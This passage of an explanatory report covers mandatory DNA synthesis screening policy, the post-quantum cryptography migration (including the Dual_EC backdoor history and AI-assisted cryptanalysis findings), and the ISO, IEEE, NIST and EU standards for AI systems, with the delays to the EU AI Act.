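The requirements phase in over 340 days and take full effect in October 2027. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly. The policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding. Esvelt thinks the 50-nucleotide minimum is too permissive and some of the wording is vague. The policy calls for a review at least every four years, which is better than the thirteen-year gap between the two sets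 of guidance but slow given that Monrad and colleagues saw the technology change in six months.

### The buyers it leaves out

NSTM-6 does not bind private laboratories, companies or individuals that take no federal money. Mehta and Hopkins cite an estimate that the federal government pays for about 75% of American life-science research, and they put American buyers at 30% to 40% of world purchases. If purchases followed research spending, the policy would directly cover between 22% and 30% of the world's orders. The real share is probably lower, because drug companies are among the largest buyers. The policy could indirectly affect more orders, since a supplier with many federally funded customers may find it simplest to screen everyone. A supplier whose customers have no federal funding lacks that reason to screen, and a person with bad intentions would look for such a supplier.

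Two bills before Congress would close the gap. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, in January. It would cover everyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or the machines that make them, to buyers in the United States. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules and would have to update them at least every two years. Auditors would test suppliers at random intervals, and courts could award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against a company. The bill would also create a way for suppliers to compare suspicious orders without exposing customers' secrets.

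The House bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August and referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), a bill tracker. Neither bill has become law. In mid-November NTI was urging their sponsors to merge them and seek enactment early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to introduce a new bill. The House has passed only a milder measure, H.R. 3029, which supports NIST's work on voluntary standards. It went to the Senate on 21 July, according to BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025).

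Europe may be the first to require screening by law. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act under which every business making or selling synthetic DNA in the EU would have to screen orders or face fines of up to 5% of annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect its adoption in 2027. Britain's October 2024 guidance resembles the American guidance of 2023. Under the British guidance, suppliers should have customers update their details every 18 months, but compliance is voluntary. New Zealand's bill has stalled in a dispute over genetically modified organisms.

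### Why an industry would ask for regulation

On 3 June 2026 an open letter organised by two policy groups, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), asked Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of DNA companies, among them Twist's chief technology officer and two founders of Ansa. They concede that evidence about the present danger from AI is "genuinely mixed" but argue that AI could well erode the barrier of expert knowledge that has kept biological weapons out of the wrong hands (reprinted in GEN's *Open Letter*, 2026).

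The AI companies were asking for a rule that others would pay for. Their safety policies set thresholds for models that could help someone make a biological weapon, and screening by DNA suppliers gives some protection if a model's safeguards fail. Their interest in the rule does not make the request wrong, and DNA makers signed the same letter.

The DNA makers' support is more surprising and has two common explanations. One is that they want fair competition, since they already pay for screening and a law would make their cheaper rivals pay too. The other is that large companies want to write rules that small ones will struggle to meet. The American Enterprise Institute's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that uniform standards would prevent such capture, but it draws on interviews with companies and scientists who had already spoken out for legislation. People who opposed legislation,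 or could not afford to comply with it, might have given different answers.

The history favours the first explanation. Companies adopted an expensive protocol in 2009, when a cheaper one was available and they had no law to shape. NSTM-6 also moves control of the list of dangerous sequences from the industry to NIST, an odd result for companies trying to run their own regulation. But the founders of the 2006 consortium said they wanted to influence the law, and parts of the industry have not welcomed compulsory rules. When Maryland considered certifying DNA suppliers in 2021, with fines of up to $1,000 a day, the state's technology trade group opposed the bill and said the matter needed federal rules, though none existed at the time.

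At least one clause changed in the industry's favour. The April 2024 draft of the White House framework covered any sequence found only in a regulated pathogen. After comments from stakeholders, the September version covered only genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity. The narrower definition made the rule cheaper to follow for large and small suppliers alike, because it left them fewer false alarms to investigate. Kevin Flyangolts, who runs the screening company Aclid, co-wrote a 2025 article defending the narrower approach. There was also a good scientific argument for the change, because many genes unique to a dangerous organism are harmless in themselves.

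A compulsory rule could still favour large companies because some of the costs of complying are fixed. Free software can check the sequences, but a small supplier would still have to pay for specialists, records and audits. The Senate bill's maximum penalty of $750,000 could close a start-up but would be a modest expense for a large manufacturer, whereas the European limit of 5% of revenue rises with the size of the company.

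## Quantum computers: encryption standards written before the threat

DNA suppliers began screening orders when a few experts could already have misused one. Cryptographers started earlier relative to the threat, setting out to replace much of the world's encryption before anyone had built a quantum computer that could break it. NIST asked for replacements in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024. In December 2026 there was still no quantum computer large enough to break the old encryption. But by then researchers using AI models had found weaknesses in some of the old methods, so the new standards were needed sooner than almost anyone had planned.

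### What the machine would break

Public-key cryptography lets two computers with no prior contact agree on a secret key over an open line. It also produces digital signatures, which prove that a website or a software update is genuine. Both uses depend on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers takes a fraction of a second, but nobody has published a practical way to recover the primes from a 2,048-bit product. The RSA method relies on that problem, and elliptic-curve cryptography, which most websites now use, relies on a related one.

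In 1994 Peter Shor of Bell Labs found an algorithm that would solve both problems quickly on a quantum computer, a machine that stores information in quantum states called qubits. The estimated size of the machine needed has fallen sharply. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå calculated that 20 million error-prone qubits could break 2,048-bit RSA in eight hours. In 2025 Gidney estimated that fewer than a million such qubits could do it in less than a week. Ciphers such as AES, which scramble the message once both sides have a key, are much less exposed. A quantum computer would at most halve the key's effective length, and users can switch to a longer key.

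Anyone able to tap a cable can store encrypted traffic today and read it once quantum computers can break the encryption, a tactic known as "harvest now, decrypt later". In December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that adversaries were already doing this.

### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, reduced the timing problem to one line. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years it will take to move to new encryption, and *z* the years until someone has the machine. There is a problem if

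*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose that data must stay secret for 10 years, migrating to new encryption takes 10 years, and a quantum computer that can break the current encryption is 15 years away. A message sent under the old encryption in year 10 must stay secret until year 20, but an eavesdropper who stored it could read it from year 15. The same problem affects every message sent under the old encryption after year 5. To prevent this, the migration would have had to begin five years ago.

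If no replacement exists yet, *y* also has to include the time it takes to write one. NIST issued its call in December 2016 and needed nearly eight years to produce standards. The US government has since given its agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys. That makes *y* 14 years, even for the systems at the front of the queue:

| Data | Years it must stay secret | The machine must not arrive before the end of |
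|---|---|---|
| Payment card details | 3 | 2033 |
| A company's product plans | 10 | 2040 |
| Medical records | 25 | 2055 |

*NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports that Microsoft and others have warned that a machine able to break public-key encryption could appear within about five years. If they are right, the work began too late for every row of the table. Waiting until the machine existed would have exposed more than a decade of additional traffic, which no later standard could have made secret again.

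The weak point of the inequality is *z*, which is a guess. Someone who thinks the machine is forty years away can put in that number and conclude there is no hurry. The formula also leaves out whether anyone would bother to record a particular message. The inequality is still a better guide than a forecast alone, because people can know *x* fairly well and estimate *y* from past migrations.

Signatures are less urgent because a forger needs a quantum computer while people still trust the signature. That makes *x* close to zero, so only *y* has to be shorter than *z*. The exception is equipment such as satellites and industrial controllers, which may check software updates against the same built-in key for decades.

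### A standard with a possible back door

NIST had a particular reason to work in the open. In 2006 it published a standard containing four methods for generating the random numbers that computers need to make keys. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier estimated that it was about a thousand times slower than the others. It also used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, whose origin nobody explained.

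The points mattered because of how the method works. The generator keeps a secret number, *s*. At each step it outputs most of the digits of *s* × *Q*, then computes *s* × *P* and takes its next secret from the result. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, and recovering the number is hard. But suppose that whoever chose the points picked *Q* first, set *P* = *d* × *Q*, and kept *d*. That person could:

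1. collect one output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the 16 missing bits, which recovers *s* × *Q*;
2. multiply it by *d*, which gives *s* × *P* and therefore the generator's next secret;
3. predict every later number, including the keys made from them.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out at a conference in August 2007. They didn't accuse anyone, since they couldn't know whether *d* existed. NIST left the method in place for six more years. In September 2013 *The New York Times*, drawing on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, reported that the NSA had worked to insert a weakness and had become the standard's sole editor. NIST immediately advised people to stop using the method, and dropped it from the revised standard in 2015. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied knowingly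 weakening anything.

Nobody has proved that the NSA held *d*, but a later incident showed that the danger was real. Juniper Networks had used Dual_EC in its firewalls with its own *Q*. In 2015 the company found that an intruder had altered its code, and researchers worked out that the intruder had replaced that *Q* in 2012. The intruder could probably read the traffic of Juniper's customers.

The Dual_EC case is stronger evidence of capture than any of the earlier cases. The NSA did not need a committee majority, because it knew far more than the other participants and they deferred to it. NIST asked a panel of outside experts, including Vint Cerf, the co-designer of TCP/IP, to review the case. The panel reported in 2014 that NIST could take the NSA's advice but had to be able to judge it and turn it down. NIST published new rules for its own process in March 2016, nine months before the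 post-quantum call. It had already run open competitions, starting with the one that produced AES, so it did not invent the format in response to Dual_EC. But after 2013 it would have struggled to get other countries to accept anything else.

Suspicion had also spread to NIST's older elliptic curves, which the NSA had generated from unexplained "seed" numbers. Anthropic's announcement *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026) traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from the clock, which makes a back door in the curves much less plausible. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library and had offered a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result.

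### Eighty-two entries

Cryptographers in 25 countries sent NIST 82 proposals by the November 2017 deadline. Entrants had to publish their designs in full and explain where every constant came from, a requirement Dual_EC would have had trouble meeting. Cryptographers, including the competitors, then tried to break the entries, and NIST published its reasons each time it narrowed the field.

| Stage | Date | Candidates |
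|---|---|---|
| Submitted | November 2017 | 82 |
| First round | December 2017 | 69 complete entries |
| Second round | January 2019 | 26 |
| Third round | July 2020 | 7 finalists and 8 alternates |
| Selection | July 2022 | 4 chosen, 4 more kept for a fourth round |

Three of the four winners became standards on 13 August 2024. ML-KEM, originally called Kyber, is for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for signatures. By late 2026, NIST had not finished the standard for the fourth, a signature method called Falcon. In March 2025 it chose another key-agreement method, HQC, as a backup in case ML-KEM fails, because the two depend on different mathematics.

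Attackers damaged several entries within weeks of publication, but two failed very late. Rainbow, a signature method first published in 2005, was one of three signature finalists. In February 2022 Ward Beullens of IBM broke its smallest version in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. SIKE, a key-agreement method with unusually small keys, advanced to the fourth round on 5 July 2022. Twenty-five days later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium published an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. The attack used a 1997 theorem that specialists had overlooked.

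Neither design was obscure, and both had survived years of expert scrutiny. If NIST had written standards from its 2020 shortlist, federal agencies could have been installing Rainbow when Beullens published his attack. The failures are good evidence for years of public testing before adoption. They are also slightly alarming, because the surviving designs could still fail in year ten.

Public attacks have continued since the standards appeared, and some are now carried out by AI models. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Mythos Preview model had recovered working signing keys for a small test version of HAWK, an entrant in NIST's current search for more signature methods. The attack took a few hours on one server, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), and a separate team used GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK in a different way. HAWK was only a candidate,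 so no one had to replace anything. Keyfactor, a security company, also describes a false alarm, an argument against lattice methods such as ML-KEM that other researchers showed to be a dead end about two weeks later.

### Did the NSA shape the result?

The competition made capture harder, but some people still suspect it. NIST consults the NSA, and in 2022 the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein sued NIST for records of its contacts with the agency. He has also accused NIST of overstating the strength of the smallest version of Kyber, which NIST disputes. Bernstein had a stake in the matter because he helped design several rival entries, one of which lost to Kyber, but he was right to ask for the records.

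The NSA's critics can't point to anything like an unexplained *Q*. Teams made up mostly of European academics and company researchers designed the winning methods, and anyone can check the constants. The NSA has also ordered the use of ML-KEM and ML-DSA in the government's classified systems. This is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because a back door that only the NSA could open would not put those systems at risk. The stronger evidence against a back door is that hundreds of outsiders with strong incentives to find a flaw have looked for one since 2017.

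The influence of commercial interests is clearer. Two sets of researchers held patents that arguably covered Kyber, and NIST negotiated licences so that anyone could use the standard free of charge. OSI had lost ground partly because its developers charged for it. NIST also dropped FrodoKEM, a more conservative design, largely because of its size. Its smallest public key is 9,616 bytes, against 800 for the smallest ML-KEM key. Companies that run large websites care about size, but so do their users, and NIST gave its reasons publicly. By November 2026, there was more reason to question that choice.

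### Old and new encryption together

NIST standardises the cryptographic algorithms, and the IETF decides how internet protocols use them. The IETF's preference for working code suited this work, because browser makers and server companies could test its drafts on live traffic. They found, for example, that some network equipment failed when the opening message of a connection was too long for one packet.

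Most of the web has adopted a hybrid method called X25519MLKEM768. The browser and the server agree on one secret with X25519, an elliptic-curve method, and on a second with ML-KEM. They derive the key from both secrets, so an eavesdropper has to break both methods. This adds about 2,300 bytes and a little more computing to each connection. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of the world's web traffic, tested a hybrid of SIKE and an elliptic-curve method on real connections. When researchers broke SIKE three years later, the elliptic-curve method still protected what people had sent.

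Some people want to drop the older half once they trust ML-KEM. In 2025 the IETF group responsible for web encryption took up a specification for ML-KEM alone, which the NSA favours for its own systems. Bernstein and several others objected that it made no sense to remove a safeguard that adds little overhead, but the chairs judged that there was rough consensus to go ahead with the draft.

Browsers adopted post-quantum key agreement quickly. Nearly 2% of the relevant connections to Cloudflare used it in March 2024, and more than half of its human traffic did by late October 2025. IPv6, by contrast, took 17 years to reach 1%. A handful of companies write the browsers and run the big server networks, and they could switch it on with a routine update. Users didn't have to do anything, and a browser connecting to an older server fell back to the old method. Some firms moved before NIST had finished.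 Zoom added Kyber to its video meetings in May 2024 (The Hacker News, 2024), three months before the final standard.

But the Cloudflare percentage covers only the connection between a visitor's browser and Cloudflare. Cloudflare often makes a second connection to the website owner's own machine, the origin server. Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* measures the share of browser requests that use post-quantum encryption and the share of origin servers that can use it. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) explains that the two numbers cannot be compared directly, because the second counts a busy server the same as an idle one. Owners of origin servers have been slower to upgrade. Cloudflare's *Automatic Key Exchange* (September 2026) describes a system that tests each server and uses post-quantum encryption wherever it can.

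Signatures are further behind, mainly because the post-quantum versions are so large. An ML-DSA signature takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve one. Opening a secure connection typically involves five signatures and two public keys, so replacing them all with ML-DSA would add about 15 kilobytes per connection. Google and others are working on a more compact kind of certificate for websites.

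Government buyers face another wait because federal agencies may use only encryption modules that have passed NIST's tests. American states waited years for certified solar inverters for much the same reason. When CyberScoop spoke to officials about the testing programme, NIST had only just tested its first post-quantum module, and one official said that progress had come "in spite of the loss" of staff.

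### Deadlines

The 2024 standards left everyone outside the federal government free to ignore them. Agencies already had a target, because a presidential memorandum of May 2022 had set 2035 as the goal for moving federal systems. Earlier deadlines for their most important systems came on 22 June 2026, when President Trump signed two orders, one promoting quantum computers and the other guarding against them (Kelley (2026), in *Executive orders seek to hasten quantum computing—and guard against its use*, describes both). Executive Order 14412 and the documents that followed it set this timetable:

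| Date | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2030 | Agencies' most valuable and sensitive systems use post-quantum key agreement |
| 31 December 2031 | The same systems use post-quantum signatures |
| After 2030 | NIST deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every key size |
| 2035 | Agencies finish their migration |
| After 2035 | NIST disallows the old methods |

Days later the White House budget office issued Memorandum M-26-15, which tells agencies to migrate in phases and submit a plan (Kelley 2026, *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption*). In October NIST published the technical timetable, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues 2026), usually known as IR 8547. In it, "deprecated" means that an agency may keep using a method at its own risk, and "disallowed" means that it may not use it. The 2024 draft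 would have deprecated only the weaker key sizes after 2030. In the final version, NIST extended this to all sizes and confirmed that hybrid key agreement can pass its product tests, according to Ivezic (2026), *NIST IR 8547 Final*.

None of this directly binds private companies, except those that sell to the government. That exception is large because suppliers of federal software also sell it to everyone else. GOSIP also relied on federal purchasing, but it failed because the products it required were scarce. This time, browsers and servers were already running the required software before the order came. Coker adds that Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan have set milestones for critical government systems between 2028 and 2030.

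### Anthropic's lattice results

ML-KEM, ML-DSA and Falcon depend on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Breaking them amounts to solving a large set of equations whose answers each contain a small added error. To keep keys short, the designers gave the grids extra structure, so a few numbers describe a whole block. Cryptographers had long worried that an attacker might exploit that structure.

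On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers of lattice results found by an internal Claude model, and one of them does exploit it. Anthropic had shown them two weeks earlier to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, which published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day as the papers. The new attack needs a quantum computer. For a fixed number of blocks, the number of steps it takes grows roughly as *n* to the power of log *n*, where *n* is the size of a block. Leaving out the constants, that is 2⁶⁴ steps when *n* is 256 and 2⁸¹ when *n* is 512. With an exponential attack, the kind cryptographers had expected, doubling *n* would double the exponent.

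However, the attack's constants are enormous. CIRG estimated that attacking the smallest ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than older attacks need. The attack's advantage also grows with *n*, so it helps little against ML-KEM, which keeps *n* at 256 and adds blocks to increase security. The panel concluded that the standards remain secure for now but that people should expect the attack to improve. Anthropic said the work lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Its other papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, the family that includes FrodoKEM.

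CIRG advised everyone to continue the transition, since a far smaller quantum computer would break RSA. It recommended the strongest version of ML-KEM that each application can support, hybrids built on different kinds of mathematics, and systems designed so that engineers can replace a method quickly. NIST had published advice on such designs a year earlier in *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025). CIRG also urged standards bodies to approve a wider range of methods, even if they are less efficient. That is a fair criticism of a portfolio in which three of the four original winners rely on the same kind of mathematics. On 3 December NIST (2026) said that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards.

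### The discoveries nobody has published

The bigger change that week concerned the old encryption. On 2 December the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move away from the old encryption and to remove several widely used methods that it does not approve for those networks. It suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap where they could not yet upgrade (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*).

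This referred to weaknesses in the mathematics behind some existing encryption, not to the lattice papers, as many people assumed. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The new standards do not share them. The companies have not named the affected methods or said how serious the weaknesses are.

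*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects informed guesses from outsiders. Valsorda inferred from the NSA's list that the discovery may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that works on an ordinary computer. Schneier heard from a source he trusts that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", a word cryptographers use for any attack that beats brute force. As of 7 December no one had confirmed either account.

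If Valsorda is right, *z* in Mosca's inequality no longer depends only on quantum engineering, and may be shorter than previously assumed. The 2024 standards were designed for a different attack, but they still help because they use new mathematics instead of longer keys for the old algorithms. ML-KEM was already running in most people's browsers when the warning came. Without it, governments would have been telling the world to abandon its encryption without a tested replacement.

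NIST's timetable did worse than its algorithms. NIST published IR 8547 on 27 October, and 37 days later it announced that a more aggressive schedule would follow. Companies sped up without waiting for it. Cloudflare moved the date for finishing its own switch from 2029 to 2027 (Cloudflare (2026)), and Anthropic and OpenAI brought theirs forward to the first half of 2027. Google plans for Chrome to stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256, according to Johnson (2026), in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration*.

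Secrecy about the findings has revived the old distrust of the NSA. It is normal to withhold an attack while people repair their systems, and the companies have good reason not to publish this one. But the public has had to rely largely on the NSA, which much of the field has not trusted since Dual_EC. Soghoian also cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the agency had halted the companies' cryptographic research and proposed rules for restarting it, including security clearances and a "first look" at new findings. Under those rules, the NSA could learn of a flaw in a public standard well before the people who rely on it. Its current advice requires less trust, because anyone can examine the replacements it recommends, and cryptographers have been publicly trying to break them for nine years.

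## AI standards from ISO, IEEE, NIST and the European standards bodies

NIST can check whether a product carries out ML-KEM correctly, because the standard specifies a calculation and testers know the right answers. Most AI standards published so far don't allow this kind of check. They describe how a company should organise its work on AI but let the company decide how good the result has to be. The European Union went further and asked its standards bodies to supply the technical detail behind a law, but they were so late that it postponed part of the law.

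### One clause of ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, responsibilities and records a company uses to run its work with AI, and it has the same structure as ISO's older standards for quality and information security. An annex lists 38 controls, and a company must justify in writing any that it leaves out.

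Clause 6.1.4, on impact assessment, illustrates how the standard works. A company has to set up a process for assessing how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society, through both intended use and foreseeable misuse. For example, a firm that sells a chatbot that answers questions about medicines has to consider what happens when the chatbot gives a wrong dose, or when someone uses it to plan an overdose. The firm has to record what it finds, take that into account in its risk assessment, and repeat the exercise at planned intervals or before a significant change.

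An outside auditor then checks that the process exists and that staff followed it, but doesn't have to test the chatbot itself. A firm that decides to accept one dangerous answer in every 1,000 could earn the same certificate as a competitor that accepts one in every 100,000, as long as both had their paperwork in order.

The standard sets no error rate because it has to suit banks and hospitals as well as chatbot makers, and no single rate would fit them all. The clause will also go out of date slowly because, unlike the 14-day limit and the 2003 solar rule, it doesn't depend on what the technology can do. But a certificate gives almost no information about how a particular model behaves.

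### Ethics in design, and the NIST framework

The IEEE's 7000 series grew out of an effort in the mid-2010s to bring ethics into engineering. Its central document, IEEE 7000-2021, describes a process for a single design project. The team studies where the system will be used, asks the people it will affect what they value, ranks those values and turns them into requirements that engineers can trace through the design. For a care-home robot, a concern for privacy might become a rule that the camera stays off in bedrooms. The standard does not settle which value takes priority when residents want privacy and their families want constant monitoring.

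IEEE 7001, one of its companions, covers transparency and comes closer to a product test. It sets levels from 0 to 5 for what a system should be able to explain to different people, such as its users or an accident investigator. An assessor can examine a robot and give it a level, but whoever is buying or regulating the robot decides what level it should reach.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. Its four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) break down into 72 outcomes. One is that the organisation has shown a system to be safe and that the remaining risk does not exceed its "risk tolerance", which the organisation sets itself. A supplement on generative AI followed in July 2024.

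| Document | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages its AI work | How safe each system has to be |
| IEEE 7000 | How a design team deals with ethical values | Which value wins in a conflict |
| IEEE 7001 | How to grade a system's transparency | The grade it needs |
| NIST framework | How an organisation finds and handles risks | How much risk is acceptable |
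| Planned EU accuracy standard | How to measure accuracy | The accuracy a system needs before sale |

Committees are writing more test methods, mostly for narrow tasks. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, counts 44 published standards and 48 in development at the ISO and IEC's AI committee in July 2026. The drafts include ways to measure how well software classifies things and processes language. None of the major titles mentions AI agents or dangerous capabilities, the subjects that most worry people about frontier AI. A company could follow every standard listed in the data sheet and still release a model that helps a novice make a pathogen, if its own risk assessment found this acceptable.

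### Who uses them

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited auditor. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold certificates for some of their AI services. Amazon's, issued in November 2024, covered four services. Each company chooses which of its products and activities the certificate covers, so the number of certificates doesn't show how much of the companies' AI has been audited. The early certificates were also issued before ISO published its rules for the auditors, ISO/IEC 42006, in 2025.

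Companies have a commercial reason to get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Business customers already ask suppliers for the equivalent certificate in information security, and a recognised audit saves both sides from long questionnaires. ISO/IEC 42001 is therefore likely to spread faster than the nanomaterial schemes, which offered companies very little in return. A company with the certificate can also satisfy its customers without changing any of its models.

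There is much less evidence that anyone uses IEEE 7000. ISO and the IEC adopted the text as their own in 2022, but that is another endorsement rather than evidence of use. Most of the published applications are case studies, some of them by people who helped write the standard. Following the standard takes time and doesn't give a firm a certificate that its customers are likely to ask for.

The NIST framework has no certificate either, and nobody keeps a register of who follows it, but some American states have given it legal weight. Colorado's AI act of 2024, as passed, gave a company a defence if it found and fixed its own violation and was otherwise following the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001. The legislature postponed the act before it took effect. Since January 2026, Texas has had a similar defence for companies that substantially comply with "the most recent version" of NIST's generative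 AI supplement or a comparable framework. Montana requires operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to write a risk policy that considers the framework.

None of these laws makes the framework compulsory, but they reward companies for following it, which gives it a stronger role than a standard has in an ordinary negligence case. The Texas wording also lets a federal agency change what the state's defence requires, so a change of government in Washington can affect that defence. In July 2025 the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

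### Europe orders ten standards

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. The Act requires these systems, in general terms, to be accurate, secure and open to human oversight, and leaves the detail to harmonised standards. In May 2023, before the Act had passed, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC, to write those standards. The two bodies had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021.

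The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (checking that a system complies). The standards were due in April 2025, according to a presentation published by the Council of the European Union. That gave the committee 23 months to write all of them, compared with the 36 months ISO allows for a single standard.

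The committee missed the deadline. In 2025 the Commission replaced its request and moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the high-risk duties were due to begin. Even if the committee had met it, companies would have had no time to read the standards before complying. That October the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts, to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

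CEN and CENELEC adopted one standard, EN 18286 on quality management, on 12 July 2026, 38 months after the request and before the Act's original start date. The Commission then had to check it, and published its reference in the EU's *Official Journal* on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules. Companies that follow the standard are now presumed to conform with the matching part of the Act.

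EN 18286 is another standard for an organisation's process, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates its effect in announcing that "This standard changes everything." It covers Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have a system for managing design, testing, records and problems after sale. The Commission had asked for a new text because ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the Act. The ISO standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's goals, so it can include financial loss, whereas the Act defines risk as the probability and severity of harm. A firm could manage the first kind of risk well and the second badly, so the ISO certificate does not carry the legal presumption of conformity.

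The other nine subjects were further behind. The risk management draft went out to national members for comment and voting in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). The cybersecurity draft reached the same stage that month, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists its planned publication date as 12 January 2027, just after the target set by the exceptional measures. The Luxembourg data sheet still listed the standards on logging, transparency, human oversight, bias and datasets as drafts in July. As of December 2026, EN 18286 appears to be the only one of the standards in legal use.

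### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing the Act's timetable in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) reported that the high-risk rules would start once support such as standards was available, and at most 16 months later than planned. Under that proposal, a slow standards committee could have delayed those rules by more than a year.

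Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them as follows:

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Used for listed purposes such as hiring, education or policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

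The regulation came out in the *Official Journal* on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, less than a week before the first group of duties would have begun. Its preamble attributes the delay to late standards and to member states, many of which had been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the Act. Cooley, another law firm, calls the missing standards the primary reason for the first postponement. They were also harder to fix quickly, because 27 countries need longer to agree on how to measure accuracy than a government needs to appoint a regulator.

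The delay will still matter after 2027 because a high-risk system whose first unit reaches the market before the duties start can continue to be sold without meeting them until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. The sixteen-month delay therefore increases the number of exempt systems. Hiring software launched in 2027, for example, could remain exempt for years if its maker does not change the design significantly.

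Fixed dates also mean the committee can't delay the law by being late again. If the remaining standards slip past December 2027, companies will have to comply without them, which will be harder for small firms that cannot afford to work out the requirements themselves. American states did the opposite with solar inverters and waited for certified models.

### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business influence in Brussels, counted 143 members of JTC 21 in January 2025 and found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies. It complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that a few large companies dominated the committee's work.

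Outsiders can't easily check this. When the group asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission said it had no documents showing them. The committee shares its minutes and participant list only with participants, and the Commission justified this on grounds of data protection and copyright (European Ombudsman). Without those records, outsiders can't trace who asked for a change to a clause, so the 55% is evidence only of who took part.

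In a 2016 case, *James Elliott Construction*, the EU's highest court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. The campaigners also argue that people therefore have a right to know who wrote them, just as they can find out how their representatives voted. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2025) makes a related complaint. It describes standard-setting as "primarily for business and by business", which it accepts as normal until a standard affects other people. An accuracy standard for hiring software affects job applicants.

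Experts can in principle join the committee by applying through a national standards body, and the consumer group ANEC says it contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning (CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026)). But the work takes years and needs funding. A Commission programme has given over €7 million to more than 900 experts across all digital standards, or roughly €7,800 each, while a large company can employ people to work on standards full time. The exceptional measures of 2025 probably increased large companies' advantage, since the small drafting group consisted of people who were already active.

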